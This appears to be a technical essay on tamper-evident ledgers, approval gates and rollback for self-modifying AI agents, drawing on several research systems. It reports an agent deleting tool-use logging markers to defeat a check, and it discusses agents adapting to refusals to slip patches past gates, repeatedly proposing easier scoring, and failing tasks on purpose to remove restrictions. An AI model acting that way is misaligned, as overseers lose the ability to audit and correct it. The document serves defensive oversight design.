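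The two versions can also run side by side for a while on the same proposals. In the example, the first blocked patch would appear in the old recorder's output but not the new one's. If the gate rarely blocks the agent's proposals, a tester can submit a patch that the gate is bound to refuse and check that an entry appears. The test patch should look like an ordinary one, since a recorder that omits blocked patches could still log any it recognised as tests.

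The old gate has to approve or reject any patch to the gate, because a faulty new gate might approve itself. If the old gate approves a flawed patch, the new gate then makes all later decisions. A person independent of the agent should therefore review such patches, and the ledger should keep the old gate's code so that somebody can rerun later proposals through it and compare the decisions.

A patch can affect the gate without changing its code. If the gate used the agent's parsing tool to read test results, approving entry 3 would change how the gate evaluates every later patch. The gate and the recorder need their own copies of any code they share with the agent, and the digest of each program should cover the libraries it loads.

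*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which an agent removed the evidence that a check relied on. The system lets coding agents rewrite their own code, while the procedure that stores the agents and chooses which ones to modify stays fixed. To catch agents that falsely claimed to have used a tool, the researchers had the code log special markers whenever an agent really used one. One agent removed the logging of these markers, against its instructions, which defeated the check. Such cases were more frequent when the researchers did not hide the checking functions from the agent. A hash chain over the log would not have exposed the change, because the agent left the existing lines alone and altered only what the code wrote from then on.

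## Why blocked changes should be recorded, and the case against

Recording every blocked patch requires extra mechanisms, such as numbered proposals and signed receipts. An operator could reasonably ask why these records are needed, since a blocked patch doesn't change the agent and the approved patches are enough to rebuild it.

There are four independent reasons to record blocked changes. The number of approvals means little without the number of proposals, refusals are evidence about how the approval gate works, repeated proposals show how an agent is trying to change itself, and statistical tests have to count every attempt.

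### How many proposals lie behind the approvals

Suppose two agents each have five approved patches, but one made six proposals and the other made four hundred. A log that records only approvals would look the same for both.

The difference matters because gates sometimes approve harmful patches. Suppose a gate approves each harmful patch with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. If all four hundred proposals were harmful, eight would pass on average, so all five approvals could easily be mistakes. If all six of the other agent's proposals were harmful, the chance of five passing would be about two in a hundred million.

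In experiments by Tayebati and colleagues, agents proposed rules for themselves and a gate approved or rejected each one. Claude Sonnet 5 finished a run of airline customer-service tasks with 24 approved rules out of 44 proposed. GPT-5.6 Luna finished a run of command-line tasks with all 23 of its proposed rules approved. The gate could not replay old sessions in the command-line runs, so it used a weaker check, which approved all 70 rules proposed across the four runs. A log of approvals alone would not show that this check had rejected nothing.

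If n harmful patches each pass independently with probability p, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With p at 2% and fifty patches, this is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%.

| Harmful patches tried | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

In practice, tries are rarely independent. If an agent submits the same patch fifty times and the gate's tests give the same results each time, the chance that the patch gets through stays at 2%. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, applies the same formula to a coding agent's repeated attempts at a bug, and notes that on some bugs a model returns the same partial fix every time. More attempts don't fix those bugs, and they wouldn't get a harmful patch past a gate that reliably catches it.

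Uncertainty about the gate also lowers the chance that at least one of many tries passes. Suppose a gate is equally likely to have no weakness or one that lets 4% of these patches through. A single try still has a 2% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of fifty passes is about 43%, because half the time no try can pass.

An agent that learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed eventually. If its chance of success starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each try, it has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty tries.

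Keeping only a count of blocked patches would supply the denominator, but it wouldn't show whether fifty tries were copies of one patch or variations on it, and the calculation depends heavily on which they were. A count also mixes harmful proposals with clumsy ones. An automated search produces many candidates and discards most by design, so a high refusal rate may be normal. Reason codes help to separate "no improvement" from "protected file", and the text of the patches shows how alike they were.

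### What refusals show about the gate

A gate can be too lax, too strict or broken, and Tayebati and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of what a log of refusals can reveal about it. They ran 16 pairs of runs across four models and four sets of tasks. In each pair, an agent worked through the same tasks twice, once as usual and once with the system that let it propose rules for itself. The gate used its replay test when it had suitable recordings. That test requires an improvement of at least 0.05 and no drop of 0.05 or more.

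The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate rejected 1,062. Of those rejections, 383 were based on replay and the rest on the weaker check. Among the 383 rules rejected on replay, 172 did not help with the failure they were written for. The other 211 did help, but they also damaged something that had worked before. One of them cut a task-completion score by 0.60.

Replay also approved 420 rules. Together with the 211, that makes 631 rules that improved the failure that prompted them, and the gate detected that a third of these caused damage elsewhere. Someone who saw only the 420 approvals could not have calculated that fraction, or known that checking for side effects made any difference.

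The true share of damaging rules may be higher or lower. Each test replayed at most two sessions that had gone well, and the gate did not choose them for their relevance to the rule, so it could miss damage in other sessions. But agents vary from run to run, and the researchers did not measure whether a second replay would give the same verdict. A drop just over 0.05 may have been chance, so some of the 211 rules may have been harmless.

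The study assumes an honest agent, so its figures don't measure how often the gate would stop one that was trying to get past it. They also don't show that the gate improved the agents' results. Task-completion scores were higher with the system in all 16 pairs, but the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only two, and the researchers did not run a version that admitted every rule at once.

A sceptic might say that a refusal records only what the gate decided, so a bad gate produces bad evidence about itself. This is a good reason to store the patch and the test results with the decision, so that somebody can test the patch again. During development, Tayebati and colleagues found that the models scoring the sessions were penalising agents for using the system's own read-only tools. In a sample of the models' explanations, 14% cited such calls as a fault. New instructions reduced this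 to 0.17% before the reported runs. An operator that discovers a fault like this after a year of use can retest the rejected patches only if it kept them.

*EVISKILL* (2026) reports a retest of this kind for Trace2Skill, an earlier system that combines many edits to an agent's skill into one revision and rejects the whole revision if accuracy on validation tasks doesn't rise. The researchers gave a language model the edits from each rejected revision and had it choose up to three that looked promising. Applying these together to the previous version of the skill improved accuracy on the training tasks, but those tasks had prompted the edits, so the gain may not carry over to new ones. Even so, the result suggests that an all-or-nothing gate discards useful changes along with bad ones.

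Sengupta's experiments show how a missing record of refusals could mislead an evaluator. He tested a coding agent on 52 real software bugs with different parts of his system switched on. With only the gate for changes to the harness active, the agent fixed 36 bugs, more than in any other configuration and seven more than in a control run with all of those parts switched off. The event log showed that the gate had accepted no changes, so the agent had run in the control configuration throughout, and Sengupta attributes the high score to chance. Without that log, an evaluator could easily have credited the gate.

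### Proposals that keep coming back

Suppose that in the month after entry 4, the example agent proposes three more changes to its scoring. One ignores capital letters, one skips tests that time out, and one moves the expected answers into a file that the agent can edit. The gate blocks all three. Each could pass for a routine repair, but together they show a pattern of proposals that would make the scoring easier. A log that records only approved changes would not show this pattern, because it would omit all three.

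If blocked patches are recorded, a program can look for such patterns by grouping the patches by affected file, reason code and similarity of text. Tayebati and colleagues' system discards a new rule if it duplicates one in force or on trial, even if the text differs slightly. It doesn't compare new rules with rejected ones, so an agent could propose a rejected rule again in the same words.

A pattern of proposals shows what the whole system keeps producing, but not what the model intends, because several ordinary causes can produce the same pattern. The original failure may keep recurring, and an agent with no memory of the refusal may find the same obvious fix each time. A web page with planted instructions may prompt the proposal whenever the agent reads it. The agent may also be right. If it reports in four proposals that the scorer rejects correct answers, somebody should check the scorer.

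In some systems, the software schedules the change requests. Sengupta's gate works with a proposer that cycles through three settings, one of which is the number of steps the agent may take on a task. The proposer raises this limit by six at a time, up to 36. A ledger of that system could show repeated requests for a larger step budget, which would look as if the agent were seeking more resources, although the program schedules them. The software can also resubmit a rejected version of the harness up to twice if the agent produced a strong bug fix while testing it. An auditor who didn't know this could mistake the repeats for persistence by the agent.

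Further checks can narrow down why a blocked change is proposed again. If the proposal returns after the original failure has been fixed, that failure is a poor explanation. If a different model proposes the same patch when given the same evidence, the cause probably lies in the task or the scoring. The most worrying pattern is when an agent has seen the earlier refusals and proposes the same change with a new stated reason each time. Even this doesn't prove that the agent has a plan, since a model trained to raise scores may try whatever might raise them.

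Reviewers could easily read too much into such a pattern, especially after an accident. But an operator can act on repeated proposals without knowing what the agent intended. If an agent has tried four times to change its scoring, the operator can move the scoring script to another machine or correct the fault in it, and both are sensible whatever the cause.

### Why a statistical gate must count failures

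Many gates test patches on a sample of tasks, so a useless patch can pass by luck. If a gate accepts a useless patch 5% of the time and an agent submits 100 of them, about five will pass. In a log that records only approvals, each of these appears to have passed a credible test. The log leaves out the rejected patches, so readers can't tell that luck alone would produce about five passes.

An error budget limits this risk over the agent's whole history. The operator sets a total, for instance a 5% chance of ever accepting a patch that brings no improvement, and gives each test a share of it. The shares shrink so that they never add up to more than the total, however many tests follow. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give one simple schedule. With a total budget δ, the k-th test gets

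α<sub>k</sub> = δ / (k(k + 1))

Sengupta builds on their gate but uses a different schedule:

δ<sub>k</sub> = δ<sub>0</sub> / (Z k log²(k + 1))

Here δ<sub>0</sub> is the total budget and Z, about 3.39, is a constant that makes the shares add up to exactly δ<sub>0</sub>. Both schedules become strict quickly. With a total budget of 5%, the allowed chance of error is:

| Test | Wu, Yin and colleagues | Sengupta |
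|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 0.61% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 0.026% |
| 50th | 0.0020% | 0.0019% |

The budget works because, for each test, the chance that a useless patch is up for testing and passes is at most that test's share. The chance that this happens at least once is therefore at most the sum of the shares, which is at most the total budget. This step doesn't require independent tests, so the bound avoids the difficulty with the 64% calculation. Each test must still be valid given everything that happened before it.

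The position in the sequence, k, counts every test, whether or not the patch is approved. If the operator left out failed tests, the agent could keep submitting useless patches, each tested at the generous first level, until one passed. Wu, Yin and colleagues therefore reserve a test's share before anyone sees its results, count failed and interrupted tests, and require that a restart not silently reset the count.

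Sengupta describes the budget at one point as covering a stream of accepted edits, but his algorithm charges for rejected ones too:

| What happens to the proposal | Charge to the budget |
|---|---|
| It would change nothing | None |
| The budget is already used up, so the gate holds the current version | None |
| It fails a pilot on one task | Full share |
| No usable comparison results, for instance because every run crashed | None |
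| It fails the full test | Full share |
| It passes the full test | Full share |

A blocked patch that reached a test therefore uses up as large a share as an approved one. If a run crashes before anybody sees a result, another try does no harm. But somebody who could see a bad result coming could crash the test and retry without using up a share. Reserving the share in advance, as Wu, Yin and colleagues do, prevents this.

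They also ran a small demonstration with an image classifier. The first proposed update improved accuracy by about 12 percentage points in the confirmation test, and the gate installed it. The second showed no improvement, and the gate rejected it. The first test used about 2.5 points of the 5% budget and the second used about 0.8. If only the approved update were on record, someone could wrongly conclude that half the budget was left.

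This premise doesn't apply to every gate. A rule that forbids edits to score.py needs no error budget, and Tayebati and colleagues' gate uses fixed thresholds that it doesn't adjust for the number of attempts. But under fixed thresholds, more attempts mean more changes that pass by chance, so anyone who later wants to estimate how many did has even more need for a count of attempts.

The practical benefit of a lifetime budget is less certain than the mathematics. In one set of simulations, Wu, Yin and colleagues compared it with testing every patch at a flat 5% level. Under the budget, 0.15% to 0.20% of simulated histories included at least one useless update, versus 3.35% to 3.95% under the flat level. Nearly all of the difference came from updates that had no effect rather than harmful ones. The budget also led to worse final performance and required more testing, because the gate rejected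 more real improvements. There is even less evidence from live use. Sengupta switched this gate off in his main runs because it was slow, and it accepted nothing in the single run that used it.

An error budget needs only a reliable count of tests, so this premise alone doesn't justify storing every blocked patch. But the count matters for safety, because anyone who can delete failed tests from the record can make the gate more lenient.

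### Volume and flooding

Storage is a weak objection to recording blocked changes in ordinary use. If an entry takes 5 kilobytes, the 1,062 rules that the gate rejected across the 16 runs of Tayebati and colleagues would fill about 5 megabytes. Reviewers' time is a stronger objection, because nobody will read a thousand refusals one by one. Grouping them by reason and similarity makes review manageable, though someone still has to read a sample from each group.

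A change counts as a proposal once the agent submits it to the gate. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model suggests many edits to another model's instructions, merges them, ranks them and keeps only the best few for testing. The discarded suggestions never reach the gate, so they are closer to drafts than to blocked changes, and the ledger can leave them out without weakening any of the four premises much. A patch that the agent does submit belongs in the ledger, even if the gate rejects it at once for a formatting error.

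Flooding is more serious because it is deliberate. An intruder could try to hide the patch that matters by having the agent submit one junk patch per second, which would add 86,400 entries a day. A limit on the number of proposals reduces the volume, but the recorder must not silently drop those above the limit, or an attacker could use a flood to create a gap in the log. Instead, it can write one summary entry per minute with the number of excess proposals and a digest of the full list, and keep the list itself in cheaper storage. The summary entries also make a flood easy to see.

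Junk proposals can also use up an error budget. Wu, Yin and colleagues calculated that a modest but real improvement has a 28.7% chance of passing their simulated test at a flat 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the level that applies to the tenth test. An intruder who submits nine useless patches could therefore keep out most modest improvements that follow. Simple checks that don't look at the test results, such as whether the patch changes anything, can reject some of the junk without using any of the error budget. Limiting how many tests each session may request would help with the rest.

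This objection applies more to careless recording than to recording itself. An attacker can flood the gate whether or not anyone keeps a log, and without a log the operator would find it harder to see what had happened.

### Dangerous and private content

Blocked patches are likely to contain worse material than approved ones, since the gate blocked some of them for that reason. A patch may include working malware, a stolen password or planted instructions. A permanent ledger of blocked patches could accumulate the material the gate was meant to keep out. If a language model later summarises the ledger for a reviewer, it could follow the planted instructions.

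Recording a blocked change in full can also preserve private data. If an agent proposes to store a customer's medical details in its memory and the gate blocks the patch on privacy grounds, copying the full patch into the ledger would still store those details.

The operator can deal with much of this by keeping the patch in a separate encrypted store, where they can erase it without breaking the chain. Few people need access to that store, and no program should run anything from it. If a language model has to write a summary, it should have no tools, so that planted instructions can do less damage.

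The operator then has to decide how long to keep the content. If the operator deletes it after 30 days, the log would still show how many changes were proposed and why they were refused. But nobody could retest the proposals later, and near-identical ones would be harder to find because digests don't reveal similarity. The operator could record which group of similar patches each proposal belongs to before deleting the text, though that label can also reveal something. Early deletion seems clearly worth the loss for a patch that contains medical details, but there is little reason to delete an attempted edit to the scoring script, which contains no personal data.

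### Should the agent see its own refusals?

An agent that can read a list of its refused changes can use it to learn how to get past the gate. If a change is refused with the reason "protected_file: score.py", the agent may instead edit a library that score.py loads. This is the 90% case from the earlier calculation, in which each refusal makes the next try a little more likely to succeed.

But recording refusals doesn't require showing them to the agent, because the recorder can write every refusal to a ledger that the agent cannot read. Leaving refusals out of the ledger wouldn't hide them from the agent anyway, since it can usually tell that a patch never took effect and may keep its own notes. The auditor would then lack the history of attempts that the agent has.

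Hiding refusals has a cost, because an agent that doesn't know what has failed may try it again. Yang and colleagues measured the benefit of showing them. Their system gives the model that proposes edits a list of recent rejected ones, with the drop in score each caused and the failures that remain unsolved. They then removed the list:

| Test | Score with the list | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
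| Answering questions from search results | 87.1 | 85.5 |
| Working with spreadsheets | 77.5 | 72.9 |
| Mathematics | 61.3 | 58.9 |

All three scores fell, but the differences are small. Elsewhere in the paper, the default settings, apparently unchanged, scored 56.5 in mathematics instead of 61.3, so a gap of 2.4 points could easily be chance. The result for spreadsheets is more convincing. *SkillNEO* (2026) takes a similar approach, with a prompt that discourages the proposing model from repeating kinds of edits that have already lowered scores.

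Yang and colleagues also guarded against a proposer that merely learns the gate's tests by taking their final scores from tasks the gate never uses. They report large gains on those tasks, which suggests that a proposer can read its refusals and still make real improvements. The result is weaker evidence about a hostile agent, because their proposer was only trying to raise the score and had no forbidden change to get past the gate.

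An operator can choose how much to reveal:

| What the agent sees | What it gains | What it can learn about the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Little | Only that the patch did not take effect |
| The decision | It can avoid exact repeats | Which patches fail |
| The decision and a short reason | It can correct honest mistakes | Which rule stopped it |
| Scores and the failed test cases | It can diagnose side effects | How to fit a patch to those cases |

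How much detail the agent should see depends on why the gate blocked the patch. If a rule about parsing dates made the agent worse at reading invoices, showing it the scores is useful and reveals little that would help an attacker. If the agent tried to change its scoring, permissions or logs, a bare "blocked" is safer. Tayebati and colleagues disclose more, letting their agent read both the audit journal and the recorded sessions used for replay. That is reasonable if the agent is honest, as they assume, but risky otherwise.

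An operator can show an agent more of its past test results if each final test uses new cases. In the protocol of Wu, Yin and colleagues, the proposer may use everything it has learned from earlier tests, including failed ones. The error bound still holds because the operator fixes the candidate before drawing new cases for its final test. An agent could therefore see full results from a set of practice tasks, while the operator kept the final cases out of its reach. If those cases come from a fixed pool, the guarantee covers only performance on that pool, so an agent that had seen the whole pool could pass without improving at anything else. The guarantee also covers only the score that the operator chose to measure. A patch that genuinely raises that score but opens a security hole would pass, whether or not the agent had read the records of its blocked changes.

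## Rollback and the ledger

A patch sometimes passes the gate and later proves harmful, and the operator then wants to restore an earlier version of the agent. Harm can also build up over many patches. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* that agents adapting to new kinds of tasks often lose abilities they already had, whether they change their workflows, skills, memory or model.

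The ledger helps the operator choose which version to roll back to. Approved entries show what each version contained, and blocked entries can show when the agent began to propose worrying changes. The operator then has to restore the chosen version without damaging the ledger.

### Erasing history or adding to it

The simplest way to roll back is to restore the whole machine from a backup. If the operator made the backup just after entry 1, and the ledger is on the same machine, entries 2 to 5 disappear, including the records of both blocked patches. The ledger now has two entries, which conflicts with a witness's record of "6 entries, b93a4f18". An intruder who cut the ledger short would cause the same conflict, so nobody can tell an honest repair from an attempt to hide entries.

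*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes how cloud systems can lose the record of a rollback. Restoring a snapshot in the ZFS file system makes the later states inaccessible, and deployment pipelines often overwrite the label that identifies the running release. An intruder with an administrator's account could therefore roll a system back and leave no proof of it.

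With an append-only ledger, the operator restores the old files but keeps every entry, and adds a new one that records who restored what and why. After the operator restores the version from entry 1, the agent's state digest is 92fb3c57, the same as after entries 1 and 2. An auditor therefore also needs the sequence number, because a state digest identifies a version but not its place in the history.

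### Keeping the old versions

An operator can use the digest 92fb3c57 to check that a set of files is the right one, but nobody can compute the files from it, so the operator also has to keep the files.

Burke and colleagues' system, REBOUND, keeps files in a store indexed by digest. Before restoring a file, the system checks that its digest belongs to the recorded history, fetches the content, hashes it and compares the hash with the digest. This exposes any substituted file even if the store's operator is untrustworthy, though the operator can still lose files.

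Instructions and harness code take up little space. If they come to 500 kilobytes and the operator saves a full copy after each of ten patches a day, a year's copies fill less than 2 gigabytes. Weights are far larger. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes 140 gigabytes, so ten versions need 1.4 terabytes. An operator who rents a model can't save its weights. If the provider withdraws the model, the operator can't restore the old agent, even with a saved copy of its harness.

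Operators may also want to delete old versions. In one of Burke and colleagues' tests, the system kept only the ten most recent snapshots (about 100 megabytes each) and deleted older content, but kept its digests and the log. Before the system withdraws a version, it adds a "tombstone", a record that bars any return to that version. Tombstones are useful for versions with a known security hole. They also matter for personal data, because restoring an old memory file could bring back a phone number the operator had deleted at a customer's request.

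### Undoing the parsing tool

Suppose the parsing tool from entry 3 turns out to drop the last line of some files. Entry 5 added a rule that relies on the tool, so the operator cannot roll back entry 3 without also dealing with entry 5. The new digest in the first row is made up for this example.

| Action | Patches left in force | State digest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove only the tool | 1 and 5 | 70be52f9 | The agent's instructions refer to a missing tool |
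| Restore the whole state after entry 1 | 1 | 92fb3c57 | A version that has run before |
| Reverse entry 5, then entry 3 | 1 | 92fb3c57 | The same version |

The last two actions produce the same agent because entries 3 and 5 are the only patches approved since entry 1. The results would differ if the gate had also approved an unrelated rule about commit messages, because restoring the whole state would remove that rule and reversing the two patches would keep it. But an agent with only entry 1 and the commit-message rule would never have run, so the gate would have to test it.

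In an emergency, restoring a whole earlier state is usually the better choice, because the operator already knows how that version behaves. If the rollback removes a useful rule, the agent can propose it again later. If fifty good patches have followed a bad one, reversing only the bad patch preserves more work.

Selective reversal also depends on knowing which patches depend on others. If entry 5 lists entry 3 as a dependency, a program can find the pair, but an author may miss a dependency. For example, the rule "compare the totals on both invoices" may work only because the parsing tool extracts the totals. Tests after the reversal might reveal the missing link, as might a search of the logs for sessions that used the rule and the tool together.

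In the original example, the operator reverses both patches, and the recorder writes:

| Field | Entry 6 |
|---|---|
| Sequence number | 6 |
| Time | 2026-09-15, 09:20:41 UTC |
| Type | Rollback |
| Proposer | On-call engineer |
| Patch | Reverse entry 5, then entry 3 |
| Origin | State after entry 1 |
| Stated reason | "The parsing tool drops the last line of some files." |
| State digest before | e8135d6b |
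| State digest after | 92fb3c57 |
| Test evidence | The agent reads the failing file in full; results digest 8ac3f05d |
| Gate version | 30d9e5b8 |
| Decision | Approved |
| Approver | Second engineer, signed |
| Previous digest | b93a4f18 |

Entries 3 and 5 are still marked "approved" because the gate did approve them. A program that works out which patches are in force therefore has to read the whole ledger, including the rollbacks.

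### Intent, completion and origin

Entry 6 is a single row for brevity. Like the installation of a patch, a rollback takes several steps, so REBOUND writes one record before it and another after it. All changes go through a reference monitor, a trusted program that runs in memory protected by the processor. For a rollback, the monitor does the following:

1. It checks that the requested versions are in the recorded history and that none has a tombstone.
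2. It appends an intent record, which names the versions to restore.
3. It appends a new version of each object, with the old content's digest and an origin pointer to the version that supplied it.
4. It appends a completion record, which lists the new versions.
5. It computes one digest over the version list, the snapshot list and the log, and seals it. A seal is a signature that also covers the current value of a hardware counter.

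The last step makes the rollback official. If the machine crashes earlier, the previous sealed state still counts as the current one.

The origin pointer lets an auditor tell a return to an earlier version from a new change. Without it, an object's history might show only that version 7 followed version 6, and the auditor would have to discover that version 7 is a copy of version 3. REBOUND's program for reconstructing a history also looks up where each content digest first appeared, so an auditor can spot returning content even if nobody declared a rollback.

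The guarantee is stronger for REBOUND's records than for the software they describe. In the deployment example, a job first redeploys the old release and then sends the monitor a request to record the rollback. If the job fails between these steps, the old release is running but the record still shows the new one. An agent's recorder can detect this mismatch by hashing the live files, as it would after an interrupted patch.

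Burke and colleagues tested REBOUND with three software projects, from a ten-line program to the SQLite database. Rolling back a release took about 20 seconds, including less than one second added by REBOUND.

### Testing the way back in advance

An operator may discover only during an emergency that nobody knows how to reverse a patch. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose testing that a patch can be reversed before making it permanent. In their system, a model writes each patch together with a plan for undoing it.

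The plan must record what the patch will overwrite. If a patch raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, the new configuration contains only the 60, so the plan must include the 30. It must also record whether the setting existed before the patch, because undoing a new setting means deleting it. A patch written as an exact difference between two versions already contains the old lines, so it is easier to reverse than an instruction such as "set the timeout to 60".

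A verifier applies the patch, carries out the undo plan and compares the result with the starting state. It repeats this from many starting states, because a plan may work only in the state the model wrote it for. To pass, a plan had to work in all ten development states and in at least 19 of the 20 hidden states in each of two groups. One group included unfamiliar conditions, such as a network port already in use.

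The researchers gave 600 tasks to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, with one attempt at each. Of the patches, 281 did their job and passed the recoverability test, 197 did their job but failed the test, and 122 did not do their job. So 41% of the patches that did their job had no working way to undo them. None of these failures involved simple configuration settings. Changes to middleware, the ordered chain of programs that requests pass through, caused 75 of them.

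The model then had up to four attempts to repair each undo plan, while the patch stayed fixed. The researchers varied the feedback it received and the set of undo operations it could use. The basic set covers configuration, prompts, tools and the choice of model. The extended set adds middleware, event listeners, files and network connections, and can undo changes to several of these in order.

| Repair method | Basic operations | Extended operations |
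|---|---|---|
| New attempts without feedback | 6 of 197 | Not reported |
| Four standard kinds of feedback | 0 of 197 with each | Not reported for all four |
| Feedback on the type of fault | 0 of 197 | 180 of 197 |
| Feedback with exact locations and differences | 38 of 197 | 167 of 197 |
| Fixed program with full access to the earlier state | 48 of 197 | 191 of 197 |

The zero in the first column is largely due to the setup. Even the fixed program could repair only 48 plans with the basic operations, and most of the rest needed operations that the system blocked. On those 48, exact feedback raised the model's successes from 0 to 38, so lack of information was a second obstacle. With the extended operations, exact feedback made the results slightly worse, but a smaller test with another model, Qwen3.8-27B, did not show this drop.

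An operator should therefore make sure that an undo operation exists for each part of an agent before allowing the agent to change that part, because asking the model to try harder won't supply a missing operation.

The number of starting states matters too. On 300 fresh tasks, checking plans in 20 development states instead of 2 cut the observed rate of false passes from 16.8% to zero. But the share of tasks that ended with a successful repair fell from 49.7% to 35.0%, because the stricter check rejected some plans that would have worked.

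Sah and colleagues also compared the model's plans with ordinary saved copies. In 300 tasks, two patches changed the harness one after the other, and the system had to undo only the first. The second patch changed either a different part of the harness or a different item in the same part.

| Method | Second patch in a different part | Second patch in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a copy of everything | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
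| Restore a copy of what the first patch touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Carry out the model's undo plan | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring everything failed by definition, since it also removed the second patch. The limited copy did better than the model's plan in both tests, and the plan never succeeded on a task where the limited copy failed. Operators should therefore save the touched files first and consider written undo plans only for things they can't copy. As the second column shows, even the best method failed nearly half the time when a later patch had changed the same part. The second patch always had to survive in these tests, so they don't cover a case like entry 5, which should be removed if entry 3 is.

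### Rewinding, forking and replaying

Some agent systems build rollback into their logs. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Amazon in which agents can write new tools for themselves. Each agent has an append-only log that only the harness can write to. Before an agent's file tool changes a file, the harness saves the file's existing contents in Git.

To rewind an agent, the harness appends a boundary to the log and restores the files the agent has changed since the chosen turn. Records from after that turn stay in the log, but the model no longer sees them. An operator could therefore remove a tool while keeping the evidence that the agent wrote it. Rewinding also removes the agent's memory of what went wrong, so the agent may propose the same tool again.

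A fork starts a new agent from a chosen point in the original agent's log. The new agent receives the conversation up to that point, and its permissions can't exceed the original's. An operator can use a fork to investigate a fault or try another approach without changing or stopping the original.

L3M includes a formal proof that restoring a saved file brings back its old bytes, assuming Git returns what it stored. The saved bytes last only until Git's routine clean-up removes them, so an operator who wants to be able to undo a patch for a year has to keep them that long.

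A rollback is easier to justify if the operator knows what the patch changed in practice. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which rebuilds an agent's working state from its log. During a replay, it reuses recorded model and tool responses where the requests match, so an unchanged run makes no new calls and doesn't send an old email again. In a strict replay, it compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference.

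An auditor could replay a run as it was before a self-modification, then replay it with the change and see where the behaviour first differs. A developer could also fork the run when the agent proposes a patch, apply the patch only in the fork and compare the outcomes. Nakajima offers both as possibilities but did not build or test a self-improving agent. Once the fork departs from the recorded run, it needs new model outputs, which can vary even for the same prompt. A developer who made only one comparison could therefore mistake chance for an effect of the patch, and would need several forks with the patch and several without.

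### An automatic trigger

People may take days to notice that a patch does harm, so some systems start the rollback themselves. Hakim, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ANNEAL*, describe an agent that repairs its written procedures after repeated failures. Each approved patch comes with the steps that reverse it and has a trust score:

ρ = (s + 2) / (s + f + 3)

Here s is the number of successes and f the number of failures since the patch took effect. A new patch starts with a score of 2/3. If its score is below 0.3 over ten tasks, the system rolls it back. A patch with only ten tasks on record is kept if it has two successes, which give a score of 4/13, or about 0.31, but rolled back if it has one, which gives 3/13, or about 0.23.

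A person's approval counts as five extra successes, so by the same formula, an approved patch that then failed every time would fall below 0.3 only at its sixteenth failure. ANNEAL sends a patch to a person for approval when the patch looks risky or its score is low, so the trigger is slowest for some of the patches that most need watching.

Hakim and colleagues report no rollbacks in their 27 main comparison runs, so these results don't show whether the trigger works. A patch that forbids a dangerous shortcut may lower the success rate, and a trigger based on task success could then remove the patch even though it works as intended. An agent could also fail on purpose to get a restriction removed. Automatic rollback seems reasonable for patches meant to improve performance, but a person should decide whether to withdraw a safety restriction. In either case, the recorder should write an entry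 with the score that set off the rollback.

### An old agent with its old ledger

An intruder can use genuine old data to undo a rollback. Suppose the intruder copies the agent and its signed ledger just after entry 3, then restores both copies a week after entry 6. The faulty parsing tool is in use again, and the ledger no longer contains the entry that withdrew it.

Every check inside the machine succeeds. The chain is intact, the signature is valid, and replaying the ledger gives c41f07a2, which matches the live agent's digest. Burke and colleagues call this a replay or rollback attack, and point out that encryption with built-in integrity checks doesn't stop it, because the data is authentic.

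If the gate keeps its error budget in the same storage, the attack also brings back an older, lower count of tests.

An outside anchor exposes the old copy. After entry 6, the witness holds a count of seven entries, while the restored ledger has four. This works only if the recorder sent an anchor after entry 6 and the operator queries the witness before the agent starts.

A hardware counter that can only increase does the same job locally. The recorder increments the counter with each entry and includes its value when it signs the head. In the example, the signature on the old ledger contains the value 4 but the counter reads 7, so the harness refuses to start. REBOUND uses a counter this way for its seals. After a crash, it raises the counter by two, which invalidates any half-finished state prepared for the next value.

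A counter works without a network connection, but a remote auditor needs a reading signed by the hardware, since the operator could otherwise report any number. Some recent processors with protected memory, including those with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, have no counter. The operator then needs a separate security chip or a counter service. A witness is simpler for an agent that changes a few times a day.

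An attacker can also interfere with a legitimate rollback. When an administrator asks which versions are available, the attacker supplies an old list with its old, valid seal. The list may still include a version the operator has since withdrawn because of a security hole. REBOUND prevents this by checking the list and the tombstones against the newest seal, so an outdated list fails the check.

### What rollback cannot undo

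Restoring the agent doesn't recall an email, cancel a payment or remove a file that somebody has downloaded. Eisenach and colleagues state that a rewind in L3M cannot undo anything that has left the machine. L3M still lets an agent send code to some outside repositories, or fetch some web pages, without asking for review, because a person has approved the destinations in advance. An action that needs no review may therefore still be impossible to reverse.

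Sah and colleagues also leave other companies' services out of their tests, and say that irreversible effects require compensation, a second action that makes up for the first. An operator can refund a payment, send a correction or replace a leaked password, but nothing comparable exists for a leaked medical record. The description of the EvoUndo package on PyPI, an index of Python software, lists drivers for databases such as PostgreSQL and MongoDB, but the paper's tests did not include them.

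The faulty parsing tool may also have caused the agent to write wrong totals into its memory, and those totals remain if the operator restores only the tools and instructions. If the agent saved a skill in a directory that it shares with other AI tools, those tools may still load it after the rollback.

The ledger can help the operator find the damage. The parsing tool was active whenever the agent's state digest was c41f07a2 or e8135d6b. If every session log begins with the state digest, the operator can search for these two values to find the sessions that need checking. Entry 6 could link to the results of that review. Someone still has to write to the customers whose invoices were wrong.

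### Should the ledger and the gate roll back too?

The ledger should never roll back with the agent, because that would erase every entry made after the restored version, including those for blocked patches and any earlier rollbacks. The gate's proposal numbers, the error budget and the list of withdrawn versions shouldn't roll back either, because they lose their purpose if they can return to earlier values. L3M has a suitable separation. The agent can't write to its log, its permissions or the ledger of agents, and a rewind restores only work that the agent could change.

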